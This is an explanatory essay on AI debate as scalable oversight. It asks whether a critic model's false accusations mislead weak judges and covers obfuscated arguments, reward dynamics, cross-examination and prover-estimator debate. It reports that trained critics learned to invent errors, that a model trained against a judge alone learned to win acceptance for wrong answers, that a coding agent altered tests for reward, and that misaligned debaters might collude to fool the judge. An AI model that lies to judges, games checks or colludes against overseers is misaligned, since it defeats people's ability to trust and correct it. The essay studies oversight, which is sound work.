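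The post proposes a way for Bob to support his accusation without finding the error. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, where the factors of the product lie. Bob knows the answer, but the copy doesn't. If the copy bluffs, Bob can show that Alice claims to know things of this kind when she doesn't. The judge doesn't have to factor anything, so this dispute about the argument is easier than the original one.

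This only works if Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows and which Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, a function whose input can't feasibly be worked out from its output. For some puzzles built from such a function, it is hard to produce even one question together with its answer. Another problem is that the copy of Alice can just say "I don't know." A commenter replied that repeated answers like this could count against her if the test questions were known to be as hard as the original ones, but that nobody had found a useful way to make this precise.

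### A novice and two experts

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before AI debate. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without becoming an expert. The novice can check some of what the experts say (their exoteric statements), but their arguments usually rest on esoteric statements, which the novice cannot check. The novice also can't tell how well the evidence supports each expert's conclusion.

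Goldman thinks watching the experts argue can still help. Suppose that whenever the second expert gives evidence, the first offers an apparent rebuttal, while the second never manages to rebut the first. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the first expert seems to be doing better, and one explanation is that they know more. Goldman calls this "dialectical superiority" and treats it as a fallible sign of expertise.

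A debater can produce this sign by making accusations. If Bob always has a complaint ready about Alice's wording or selection of evidence, he will appear to have an answer to everything. Goldman notes that quick, smooth replies may suggest that an expert has thought about the subject, but that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. The risk that such replies will mislead a judge is greater with a model trained to debate by being rewarded for winning, since that training amounts to a great deal of coaching.

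Goldman looks at four other kinds of evidence, most of which lose much of their value in a debate between two copies of one model. The novice could ask how many other experts agree, or ask third parties which expert is more competent. Goldman shows that agreement counts for nothing if the people who agree are only echoing someone. If *X* and *Y* both believe a claim *H*, the strength of the evidence is

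P(*X*, *Y* | *H*) / P(*X*, *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

where each symbol *X* or *Y* in the formula stands for that person's believing *H*. If *Y* is just as likely to follow *X* when *H* is false as when it is true, the last fraction is 1, and *Y* adds nothing.

Suppose a judge who thinks an accusation is equally likely to be true or false asks a model that upholds 80% of true accusations and 20% of false ones. If the model upholds this one, the judge should become 80% confident in it. A second, independent opinion that was equally reliable and also upheld the accusation would raise this to about 94%. If the second opinion instead comes from a copy that always repeats the first, the judge should stay at 80%, however many copies agree.

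Goldman also recommends looking for bias. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Looking for bias helps when one expert has a stake and the other doesn't. In a zero-sum debate, each debater gains what the other loses, so bias gives the judge no reason to trust one over the other.

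Goldman thinks track records are probably the best evidence, because novices may later be able to check a claim they can't check today. An ordinary person in 2000 couldn't tell whether a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 was right, but anyone there on that day could. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert, and can then give some weight to people whom that expert has trained or vouches for.

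A judge could do something similar by keeping a record of accusations that somebody later checked. But track records help most when they distinguish the two speakers. If one model plays both sides, Alice and Bob have the same record, which shows only how often the model's accusations are true. Goldman admits that novices can rarely look up the records they need, and that a juror cannot do so during a trial. He calls his conclusion mixed because the method defeats complete scepticism but leaves many novices with little evidence.

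### Moving up a level

In *Metadialogues* (2002), Erik Krabbe defines a metadialogue as a dialogue about a dialogue and calls everything else ground level. In one of his examples, Iceland wanted full membership of the International Whaling Commission in 2002, but reserved the right to stop observing the ban on whaling. The members stopped discussing whaling and argued about whether Iceland could take part. Then the chairman refused to allow a vote, and the delegates argued about how to conduct the argument over Iceland's participation. According to Krabbe, this last stage consisted mostly of yelling, and Iceland stayed out.

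Krabbe worries about a regress, because any criticism of a move can itself be criticised. Melchior (2024) analyses a more general version, the claim that people can't use argument to agree on what makes arguments rational, because they would need that agreement before any argument could persuade them. Krabbe also worries about fairness. People need to be able to object to an improper move, but their opponents need some protection against nit-picking and baseless charges.

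Under Krabbe's proposed rules, if Bob objects to one of Alice's moves, he has to argue that it is not allowed. If he succeeds, Alice withdraws the move and pays the costs of the metadialogue. If he fails, her move stands, Bob pays, and his next move has to be about the original question. The same rules apply to objections to moves at higher levels. Krabbe would reserve this procedure for charges of foul play. Disagreements about meaning or ambiguity could stay at the ground level, where nobody has to be blamed for them. In the drug debate, Bob could ask what "halves the risk" means in absolute terms without any penalty, but he would risk one if he accused Alice of trickery.

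Krabbe acknowledges that the rules don't stop the regress. A player who is about to lose a metadialogue can avoid the penalty by moving up another level before the loss becomes clear. Krabbe's only advice to someone facing such an opponent is to abandon the dialogue. He suggests that a top level, where nobody may object, "may work for machines", though it seems dogmatic for people.

A developer can stop the regress by limiting the levels of accusation it allows between two AI debaters, but that doesn't make the verdict more accurate. If the last permitted accusation wins automatically, the outcome depends on who speaks last, as in Shah's worst case. If the judge decides, the judge has to know whether the accusation is true, which was the original problem. Penalizing the loser has a similar limitation, because a judge who can't tell true accusations from false ones will penalize honest accusers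 as often as dishonest ones.

Innocenti (2020), in *Halting retreats to metadialogues*, defends the idea of penalties by looking at how people impose them in practice. Her example is the online argument over the phrase "not all men", which some men use in reply when women discuss harassment and violence. One side sees the reply as a fair correction of an overgeneralisation, and the other sees it as a way to derail the discussion. Innocenti studies a 2014 post by the writer Brenda Wambui that penalises people who use the phrase by openly directing contempt and outrage at them. Wambui risks resentment from readers who think she has gone too far, and Innocenti argues that her willingness to take this risk gives readers a reason to take her demand seriously.

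This shows that a penalty need not come from a formal judge. It also shows that a penalty may achieve little, since Innocenti notes that the post didn't end the derailments. Even if Wambui's side had won the argument about the phrase, the discussion of sexism would have stalled in the meantime. A false accusation can do similar harm in an AI debate with limited turns, because Alice may refute it completely and have no turns left to discuss the drug.

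The two sides in this dispute criticise how each other argues, one using the term "overgeneralisation" and the other "derailing". The philosopher Scott Aikin calls a general difficulty with such terms the Owl of Minerva problem, after Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk. People come to understand bad arguments after the fact, and they invent terms such as "straw man" to describe them. Once the terms become part of ordinary argument, people start accusing fair opponents of attacking straw men. Aikin offers no permanent cure. People can learn to recognise and name the misuse, but others can misuse that name in turn. A judge who has studied a list of manipulative tactics could face the same problem, since a debater who knows the list can accuse its opponent of anything on it.

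### How often the worst case arises

The best reply to this is that the weakness debates about arguments inherit in the worst case may seldom matter in ordinary debates. For his argument, Shah assumed that *every* statement has a convincing reply. He also considered a middle case, where most chains of reply end quickly and a few go on forever. In that case, honesty is usually the better strategy, although a debater can sometimes switch to a dishonest one that does equally well.

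Obfuscated arguments may also be harder to build than the RSA-2048 example suggests. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. This is easy with prime factors, because a factor could be almost anywhere, but it may often be difficult, and researchers may be able to recognise the cases where it is easy. A reply said that weaker versions probably occur often. For example, if Alice is asked for the best of something, she can give the best answer she has found while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. But in most such cases, Bob could expose her if he had more time or computing power than she did, so the judge could give each side the advantage in turn and see whether the answer changed.

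The evidence from people is also weaker than it first appears. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in their physics arguments. They also thought obfuscation was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater can already use ambiguity or deliberately misread the opponent. But a commenter on their post warned that people may be bad at obfuscation and AI systems may be better.

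A judge who is weak on one subject need not be equally weak on another. A judge who can't read the trial report can still notice that Alice has given two different lengths for the trial. Bob's test with two primes of his own likewise turns an accusation the judge couldn't assess into a question with a known answer. Some disputes are therefore easier at the meta level, although the sceptical argument shows that this isn't guaranteed.

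Relying on the usual case is difficult because training rewards a debater for finding unusual ones. If false accusations work on only one question in a hundred, a model that plays enough debates may learn to recognise that question, or to steer other debates towards it. Demski answered that a mostly honest model might never learn to do this. It would have to become good at lying all at once to benefit, because small, clumsy attempts would lose. He offered this as the best version of his position, and said that it would be hard to become confident in its assumptions.

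## The case that false accusations can be tolerated in training

Demski hoped that a mostly honest model would never get good at lying. Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team doesn't need this to be true of the critic, Bob. In their post about debate training, Kenton and colleagues write that they mostly don't care what Bob does, as long as training makes Alice's first answer correct and honest.

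### Bob as a defence attorney

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues introduced the idea of keeping only the answer, although they noted that a model could still simulate a debate to strengthen it. They also hoped that both debaters would learn to tell the truth. Kenton and colleagues need only Alice's first turn to be honest. They discard the rest of the debate, so users don't read Bob's lies.

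They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, since his job is to make the strongest case he can against Alice's solution, whether or not it is correct. Bob may lie, and they would still regard this as "the correct operation of the debate protocol". The comparison is loose, because a real defence attorney can argue for a guilty client but generally may not tell the court something he knows to be false. They want Bob to be as persistent as the attorney. If he could stop searching for errors whenever a solution looked fine, he might miss a subtle one, and Alice would be rewarded for it.

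This only works if Bob is more persuasive when he is right. Kenton and colleagues expect him to be, since a flawed solution gives him real errors to attack. They also warn the judge, in its instructions, that Bob will look for flaws even when the solution is correct. A judge who takes the warning seriously will give little weight to the fact that Bob has complained, and more to the specific flaws he alleges.

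In a training experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, another group of researchers found that Alice's answers improved while Bob learned to make spurious complaints. The group said one could argue that this is acceptable if only the quality of the answer matters. But they thought the spurious complaints might be their most important finding, and they considered Bob's incentive to make them a flaw in the rules.

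### Why Alice can learn from an unfair judge

Suppose Alice writes many answers to the same question, and half of them are correct. The learning algorithm makes answers with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. Her training therefore depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. The figures below are invented for illustration.

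| | No critic | Critic who often accuses falsely | Critic who nearly always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct answer | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Acceptance gap | 40 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Average acceptance | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| Advantage of a correct answer over the average | 20 points | 10 points | 0 points |

In the middle column, Alice loses 70% of her debates when she is right and 90% when she is wrong, so training still moves her towards correct answers. In the last column, a correct answer earns no more than a wrong one, so training does not teach her to be correct.

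Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for a common type of training that compares several answers to each question. They call the acceptance gap *J*. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, it changes during training at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* sets the size of the training steps and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. The size of *J* affects only the speed. In the example, *σ* falls from about 0.46 to 0.40 when Bob joins in, so Alice starts learning at about 57% of her former speed.

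Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. However, the model has to answer a question correctly at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no correct answer to reward.

This only partly supports the DeepMind team's view, because the errors in that experiment were artificial noise, unlike Bob's accusations. The theory also treats all wrong answers as equally likely to fool the judge, but training will push a model toward any exceptions. Suppose the judge accepts one unusual kind of wrong answer 40% of the time, and accepts the rest so rarely that wrong answers still win only 10% of the time on average. If correct answers win 30% of the time, the average gap is still 20 points, but Alice wins most often by learning to give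 the unusual wrong answer. To prevent this, Bob has to find what is wrong with that answer and convince the judge of it.

The search for exceptions is also the reason to include Bob. By the table's figures, Alice would learn faster without him, because the gap would be 40 points instead of 20, but that gap may not last without a critic. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against the judge alone, it learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Bob's false accusations are worth tolerating if the smaller gap lasts longer.

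If the gap closes altogether, Alice may still learn something other than how to be right. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines an experiment on reading questions in which the stories were cut so heavily that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. A model without that information can't learn to be right, so it might well learn to be persuasive instead.

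### Better answers and less reliable verdicts

Improving Alice's answers and informing a judge are different aims. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) measured success by how often the judge reached the right verdict after reading a debate. The research group Arcadia Alignment, which published *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* in 2026, cares mainly about the proposer's accuracy and points out that the proposer can improve even if the judge doesn't, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

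With the figures in the table's middle column, Alice's accuracy and the judge's can even move in opposite directions. When half of Alice's answers are correct, the judge reaches the right verdict 60% of the time. If training raises her accuracy to 80% and the judge's acceptance rates stay the same, the judge is right only 42% of the time, because Alice is usually right and the judge usually sides with Bob. About three quarters of the answers the judge rejects are then correct.

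The verdicts are still slightly informative. An answer that survives Bob's attack is 92% likely to be correct, compared with 88% for an answer the judge accepts without hearing from him. But only about a quarter of answers survive, and a developer would have to know the acceptance rates to interpret a rejection. Measuring those rates requires some questions with known answers.

This makes training hard to monitor. If Alice starts winning fewer debates, her answers may be getting worse, or Bob may be getting better at lying. Kenton and colleagues could check her answers against known mathematical solutions, but they want to use debate for tasks where nobody knows the answers. For those tasks, they suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge not used in training, and having people audit the results. They also say that debate makes monitoring less critical, because Alice's accuracy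 stayed near its peak, so nobody had to stop training at exactly the right moment.

In that experiment, though, the judge's verdicts also stayed fairly reliable, so it is weak evidence about training with unreliable verdicts. A test with a weakened judge is more relevant. In that test, a Bob instructed to mislead kept inventing errors and made the verdicts worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. This directly supports tolerating a lying critic, at least in mathematics.

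### Writing for a hostile reader

Bob responds after Alice, so he can tailor his attack to what she wrote, but she has to guess what he will attack. Kenton and colleagues call this "conservative" because it forces her to give an overwhelmingly convincing solution at the start. They instruct her to prepare for adversarial review and make her reasoning easy for a weaker judge to follow.

In the drug debate, this could do some good. If Alice expects Bob to attack the phrase "halves the risk", she can open with the underlying figures, which is a better answer even if his accusation would have been false. But she might also leave out something the patient ought to know, such as that the trial included very few people over 80, because Bob could quote it as an admission that her case is weak. If such admissions lose more debates than they win, training will discourage them, and patients will get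 answers that are harder to attack but less informative.

This objection is untested. Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer to each mathematics problem, and that answer is right or wrong however defensively Alice writes. But in a version without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked at a lower level when they asked her to write numbered steps of limited length. They suspect that the formatting took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics. This suggests that making a solution easier to check can make it worse, though it isn't evidence about pressure from Bob.

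### One model in both roles

The model keeps what it learned from writing Bob's critique even after the critique is discarded. One model plays both debaters, so rewards in either role change the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The model that answers a user has therefore also been rewarded for false accusations.

This is worrying given the DeepMind team's reason for using debate. They want to prevent emergent misalignment, where a model rewarded for one kind of misbehaviour starts to misbehave more widely. Their example is a coding agent that earns a higher reward by altering the tests its program has to pass. If rewards for cheating on tests can have this effect, rewards for inventing errors might too. The default instructions described Bob as an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, so training in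 effect rewarded the model for disobeying an instruction to be honest. As a result, Bob rarely conceded by late in training.

An openly adversarial role might be safer, since Bob wouldn't be breaking a rule by attacking a good answer. Kenton and colleagues also tried such a role, telling Bob never to suggest that a solution was correct and, if he couldn't find an error, to point the judge to the part that most needed checking. Bob learned the same nitpicking, but they didn't test whether the new instructions affected the model's honesty elsewhere.

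Nobody has yet shown that the habit carries over from Bob to Alice. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and scheming to future work. Giving the two debaters separate weights might help, but the paper notes that this would double the memory required. It raises the option because the roles may interfere with each other's learning, not to address dishonesty.

A developer could also avoid the problem by not training the critic. Arcadia Alignment simulated training by generating many answers and favouring the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic told never to concede generally improved the selected answers. Also favouring the critiques that hurt Alice most did not measurably improve accuracy. This suggests that Alice may need an opponent who always objects, but that the opponent does not have to learn which lies work on the judge.

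Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where fixed critics did no better than no critic. They concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment says that its questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too light, for a better critic to matter, which may explain the disagreement.

### When someone needs the verdict

Sometimes a user needs the verdict itself. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the examples of testing a hypothesis about how a model works internally and deciding whether a data centre's logs rule out a large unauthorised training run. If a false accusation misleads an inspector checking the logs, it doesn't help him that similar accusations might make a future model more careful.

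Kenton and colleagues mainly want to use debate to train a good model. As a separate use, they suggest that developers could sometimes run a full debate on the trained model's work to catch bad behaviour. They prefer to train with debate first because two models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, whereas they expect a model that begins training better aligned to learn to compete instead.

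But by these later debates, Bob would have learned that false accusations are rewarded. If he objects to every answer, the inspector can't treat an objection as a sign that something is wrong. His false accusations may also make his real discoveries less credible. Arcadia Alignment noticed that its critics, which had no private space to reason, often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a genuine one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. An inspector could still use Bob's objections as a list of places to look, if each one takes little effort to check.

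## Which accusations a weak judge can check

How easily an inspector can check one of Bob's objections depends on what it alleges. The inspector can quickly confirm that a log entry is missing, but checking a claim that the whole log gives a false impression may take as long as checking the log itself. This difference also divides the optimists from the sceptics, because a dispute about manipulation helps a weak judge only if it ends in a question that the judge finds easier than the original one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgement.

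### How accurate the final decision can be

Suppose a judge picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time. Bob accuses Alice of inventing a quotation, and the judge decides the debate on this dispute alone. If the judge is right about quotations 95% of the time, and whoever is right about the quotation always has the right answer, the judge now picks the right answer 95% of the time.

If Bob instead accuses Alice of misleading framing, and the judge is right about framing 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy doesn't improve. Counter-accusations don't help either if the judge is also right about each of them 60% of the time, because the verdict on the last one decides all the earlier disputes.

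In practice, the debater who is right about the accusation may still have the wrong answer. An honest debater can misquote by accident, and a dishonest one can quote perfectly. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy on the accusation, and let *c* be the share of debates in which the debater who is right about the accusation also has the right answer. The judge can get the answer right by judging the accusation correctly when it points the right way, or by misjudging it when it points the wrong way. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to which way it points, the final accuracy is

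*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

| | *c* = 100% | *c* = 80% | *c* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is right about the accusation 95% of the time | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| Judge is right about the accusation 60% of the time | 60% | 56% | 52% |

So an accusation can be easy to check and still not be worth checking. In the top right cell, the judge is almost never wrong about the quotation, yet it does slightly worse than it would by ignoring the quotation. A rule that makes a debater lose for one exposed falsehood therefore works only if debaters with the right answer rarely make false statements.

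Each extra level adds another place where this connection can fail. If the judge is 95% accurate on the last accusation, and the answer at each level correctly indicates the answer at the level below 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 86% one level down, 79% two levels down and 73% three levels down. A judge can avoid some of this loss by treating an accusation as one piece of evidence instead of letting it decide the debate, but the judge then has to know how much weight to give it.

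People sometimes find criticism easier to judge than the original work. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave graduates multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered directly, some first compared two people's solutions, and some also compared two critiques of those solutions. Accuracy on the mathematics questions was 66%, 82.5% and 91% respectively, and a further level of critique raised it to 94%.

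Much of this gain came from the extra effort put into each answer. When Wen and colleagues took a majority vote among direct answers, using about as much total effort as the critique of critiques, the vote was right 82% of the time. The critique of critiques still did about 9 points better on mathematics, but on an English reading test a vote among ordinary critiques did just as well. When AI models wrote the solutions and critiques, people's accuracy usually rose for two levels of critique and then fell slightly. In the mathematics test with the larger model, it went from 44% to 69% to 70% to 66%.

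The experiment supports one of the optimists' claims, that a critique can direct a judge to the step that matters. But nobody in it was rewarded for misleading the judge, so it can't show whether a false critique is easy to recognise.

### Quotations and contradictions

Developers can have a program check whether quotations are genuine, so that the judge doesn't have to. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses the same system in its instructions for AI judges, which class any phrase in ordinary quotation marks as unverified. If one debater accuses the other of making up a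 verified quotation, the judge knows the accusation is false without having to trust either of them.

Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two possible answers. When judges could question a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time. That model also had the quotation tool, so the tool can't account for the difference between 78% and 88%, but a debate adds an opponent who can quote passages that a single model leaves out.

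An exact match proves only that the quoted words appear in the source. Suppose the trial report says, "An earlier study, since withdrawn, found that the drug halved the risk." Alice could quote only "the drug halved the risk", and the tool would verify it. Bob would then have to accuse her of quoting out of context, which he could support by quoting the whole sentence. The tool also gives a quotation with one wrong word the same label as an invented one, which can make an innocent mistake look dishonest.

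Contradictions are easy to check if both statements are clear, but a debater can avoid making clear statements. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this problem in *Writeup*, which covers physics debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together, depending on which helped at the time. The honest debater could explain the switch, but not reliably within the space allowed, and the judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

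One remedy for ambiguous claims is to let a debater cross-examine a saved copy of the opponent. Suppose Alice says that patients on the drug "did better", so the drug prolongs life. If "did better" means that fewer fell ill, the claim is true but doesn't support her conclusion. If it means that fewer died, it would support her conclusion, but it is false. Bob asks a copy of Alice, saved when she made the claim, which meaning she intended. The copy has no information about which part of her argument Bob will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that suits her later. If it says "fewer died", Bob disputes the claim. If it says "fewer fell ill", he disputes the step from illness to survival. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

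The judge now only has to check whether two short answers agree, rather than decide whether Alice is being slippery. In the complexity-theory version of debate, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are too long for the judge to read even in outline. Barnes and colleagues also worried about training, because a dishonest debater would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent's copy of the model while coordinating with its own copies. They thought the resulting game had no equilibrium.

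Cross-examination can also produce false accusations. Under the proposed rules, Bob can ask his question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest Alice gives a careless answer 5% of the time, he has about a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer in ten tries. Showing the judge all ten answers would make it clear that the careless one was unusual, but the judge would have more to read.

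Nobody can save a copy of a person, so for human debaters Barnes and colleagues suggested, but hadn't tested, using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If Bob suspected Alice of changing her story, her teammate would answer the same question, and Bob's teammate would try to guess which answer came from whom. A correct guess would win the debate. This version had a worse problem. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should make the accusation whether or not they believed it. Another commenter proposed asking both teammates yes-or-no questions and comparing the answers, but then saw that an accuser could ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree.

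Judges were told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so any debater they caught misleading them should lose. Judging this way is easier than weighing two whole arguments, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on *c*, because both debaters may say false things during training. One commenter thought that punishing the first proven lie might still favour the more honest debater, but worried about judges rewarding a debater for being right about an irrelevant detail.

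### True statements that mislead, and intent

Cross-examination doesn't help much if every statement is clear, consistent and true. Alice might say that the drug halves the risk, that the trial was large and that side effects were mild. Bob accepts all three claims but thinks they give the wrong impression, because the risk was only 2 in 10,000 to begin with.

Bob can still object by using the meta-debate question that Barnes and Christiano added, about which answer is better given everything said in the round. He can choose it as the subject of the next round and argue that a tiny initial risk makes the drug a poor choice for this patient. If he can quote the figures from the trial report, the accusation becomes a dispute about two numbers and what they mean for the patient.

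Barnes and Christiano also had debaters argue about which answer is better instead of whether a statement is true. This format suits the drug debate because "halves the risk" is true in both versions of the trial, so the judge would learn nothing by confirming it.

But the added question doesn't always make the dispute easier to judge. In the version where the risk falls from 30% to 15%, Bob can use the same question to make a false accusation. He might say that Alice's figures come from an unusual group, or that she has left out something important. The judge then has to decide whether a missing fact would change the answer, which requires already knowing a good deal about the answer. The judge's accuracy improves only if the next round leads to something the judge can check, such as a verified figure.

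Some accusations about selection are still easier to check than others. If the debaters share a list of trials, the judge can check theaccusation "My opponent cited the two trials that succeeded and left out the five that failed" by counting, but has nothing to look at if the accusation is only "My opponent is cherry-picking." The more specific accusation also raises *c*, because missing trials bear directly on whether the drug works.

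None of these devices shows whether Alice meant to deceive. Bob could ask a saved copy of her why she chose the percentage, but a deceptive copy can give the same answer as an honest one, that it is the standard way to report a trial. The judge can check the results of a deception, such as an invented quotation, a shifting definition or a missing figure, but Bob can allege any of these without mentioning intent. Once he has proved one, adding that she did it on purpose tells the judge little more about the drug. If he can't prove any, the judge has only his word that she meant to deceive.

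### When the argument is too tangled to check

The hardest accusation to reduce to something a weak judge can check is that Alice's argument hides an error somewhere, because Bob may be right without being able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob doesn't have to find it. He estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

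In outline, the procedure works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward for agreeing with a random answer drawn according to his estimate.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. This lets him say, for instance, that exactly one is false without saying which.
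4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rules work out whether the main claim would then hold. Alice gains if this result differs from his earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim to examine next. Bob's probability for it is now the figure that she can challenge.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge answers one small question directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how it compares with Bob's last figure.

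Suppose Alice is right that the drug works and Bob dishonestly gives it a 30% chance. If he then gives her subclaims high probabilities that together imply a 95% chance, he has contradicted himself, and she earns 0.65 on average, before scaling, for saying his figure was too low. He can avoid this by understating the subclaims as well, but then she picks the one he understated most. Eventually he has to give an honest figure or face the judge. The rewards grow each round so that what she earns by catching him late outweighs anything she lost earlier.

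Now suppose Alice is wrong and has hidden one error among ten subclaims, where neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false. If Alice bets that one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to identify the false subclaim, so he would have lost.

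Bob can still lie in the same way about a sound argument. Suppose Alice's proof has 1,000 correct steps and needs all of them. Bob can claim that one is wrong while giving each step a 99.9% chance of being correct. Alice knows he is lying, but whichever step she picks, his figure is almost right, so she earns almost nothing for exposing him. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Alice can find a stable argument, one where small errors in the parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of being wrong.

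When two thirds of studies support a drug, *ρ* = 4, because someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority. If Bob understates each study by 1 percentage point, he can justify understating the conclusion by at most 4 points. In the 1,000-step proof, he can deny the conclusion completely by understating each step by a tenth of a point.

Without stability, an honest Alice does badly, as a liar does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules don't separate true unstable arguments from false ones. Bob's accusation that an argument hides an error succeeds against obfuscated arguments, but it also succeeds against sound arguments that depend on every step, where it is false. The researchers suggest that debaters might give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use this procedure for claims that rest on a body of uncertain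 evidence.

The current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently. The theorem's guarantees hold on average over many questions. The rewards push training towards correct answers, but the judge may still be wrong in any one debate, so the result is less useful to someone who needs a verdict. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so developers can't run it and have to hope that training finds something similar. The bound on the computing power he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

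### Objections to prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gave a shorter account of the earlier version, and several researchers challenged it in the comments. Beth Barnes admired the theory but thought it should change few minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the theory didn't solve the examples in her original work with Christiano. The difficulty in those examples was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and fragile. Requiring stability excludes many of the honest ones, including any proof that needs every step to be correct.

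The corrected definition lets errors grow by the factor *ρ*, but a long proof needs a large *ρ*, and the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward that shrinks rapidly as *ρ* grows, so Barnes's objection still applies. She hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one, as with the honest debater's proof in the RSA-2048 example. Irving agreed with her assessment.

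Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. She could then steer away from it, or use that knowledge to bet against his estimates. Irving replied that the theory assumes Alice and Bob have the same abilities, and that letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context should stop her from hiding things from him. He conceded that the argument fails if Alice is a stronger model than Bob or a very different one.

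It is also unclear how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that Alice can build one if she has enough independent evidence, since a majority of independent sources can be right even when some are wrong. But ten trials that share a faulty dataset are not independent, and the judge may not know about the dataset. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post on using AI to do safety research, argues that existing debate protocols may not work, partly because we lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. If Bob accuses Alice of counting the same evidence ten times, the judge has to decide how her sources are related, which may be harder than reading any one of them.

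### Errors that recur at every level

All these devices end with a question that the judge is supposed to answer well. Random mistakes in those answers are fairly harmless. If a judge is right 60% of the time at each of five levels, and every verdict bears equally on the answer, a majority of the five verdicts is right 68% of the time when the mistakes are unrelated. But if the same misunderstanding causes the mistake at every level, all five verdicts are wrong together, and the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

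Suppose a judge distrusts anyone who cites percentages. Alice accurately says that a drug halves the risk, and Bob calls this misleading. She replies that the risk falls from 30% to 15%, and the judge trusts her less for citing percentages. If she then accuses Bob of exploiting the judge's distrust, she has to cite more percentages to show that she used them fairly. The judge's bias therefore affects the dispute about Bob's tactics as well as the dispute about the drug.

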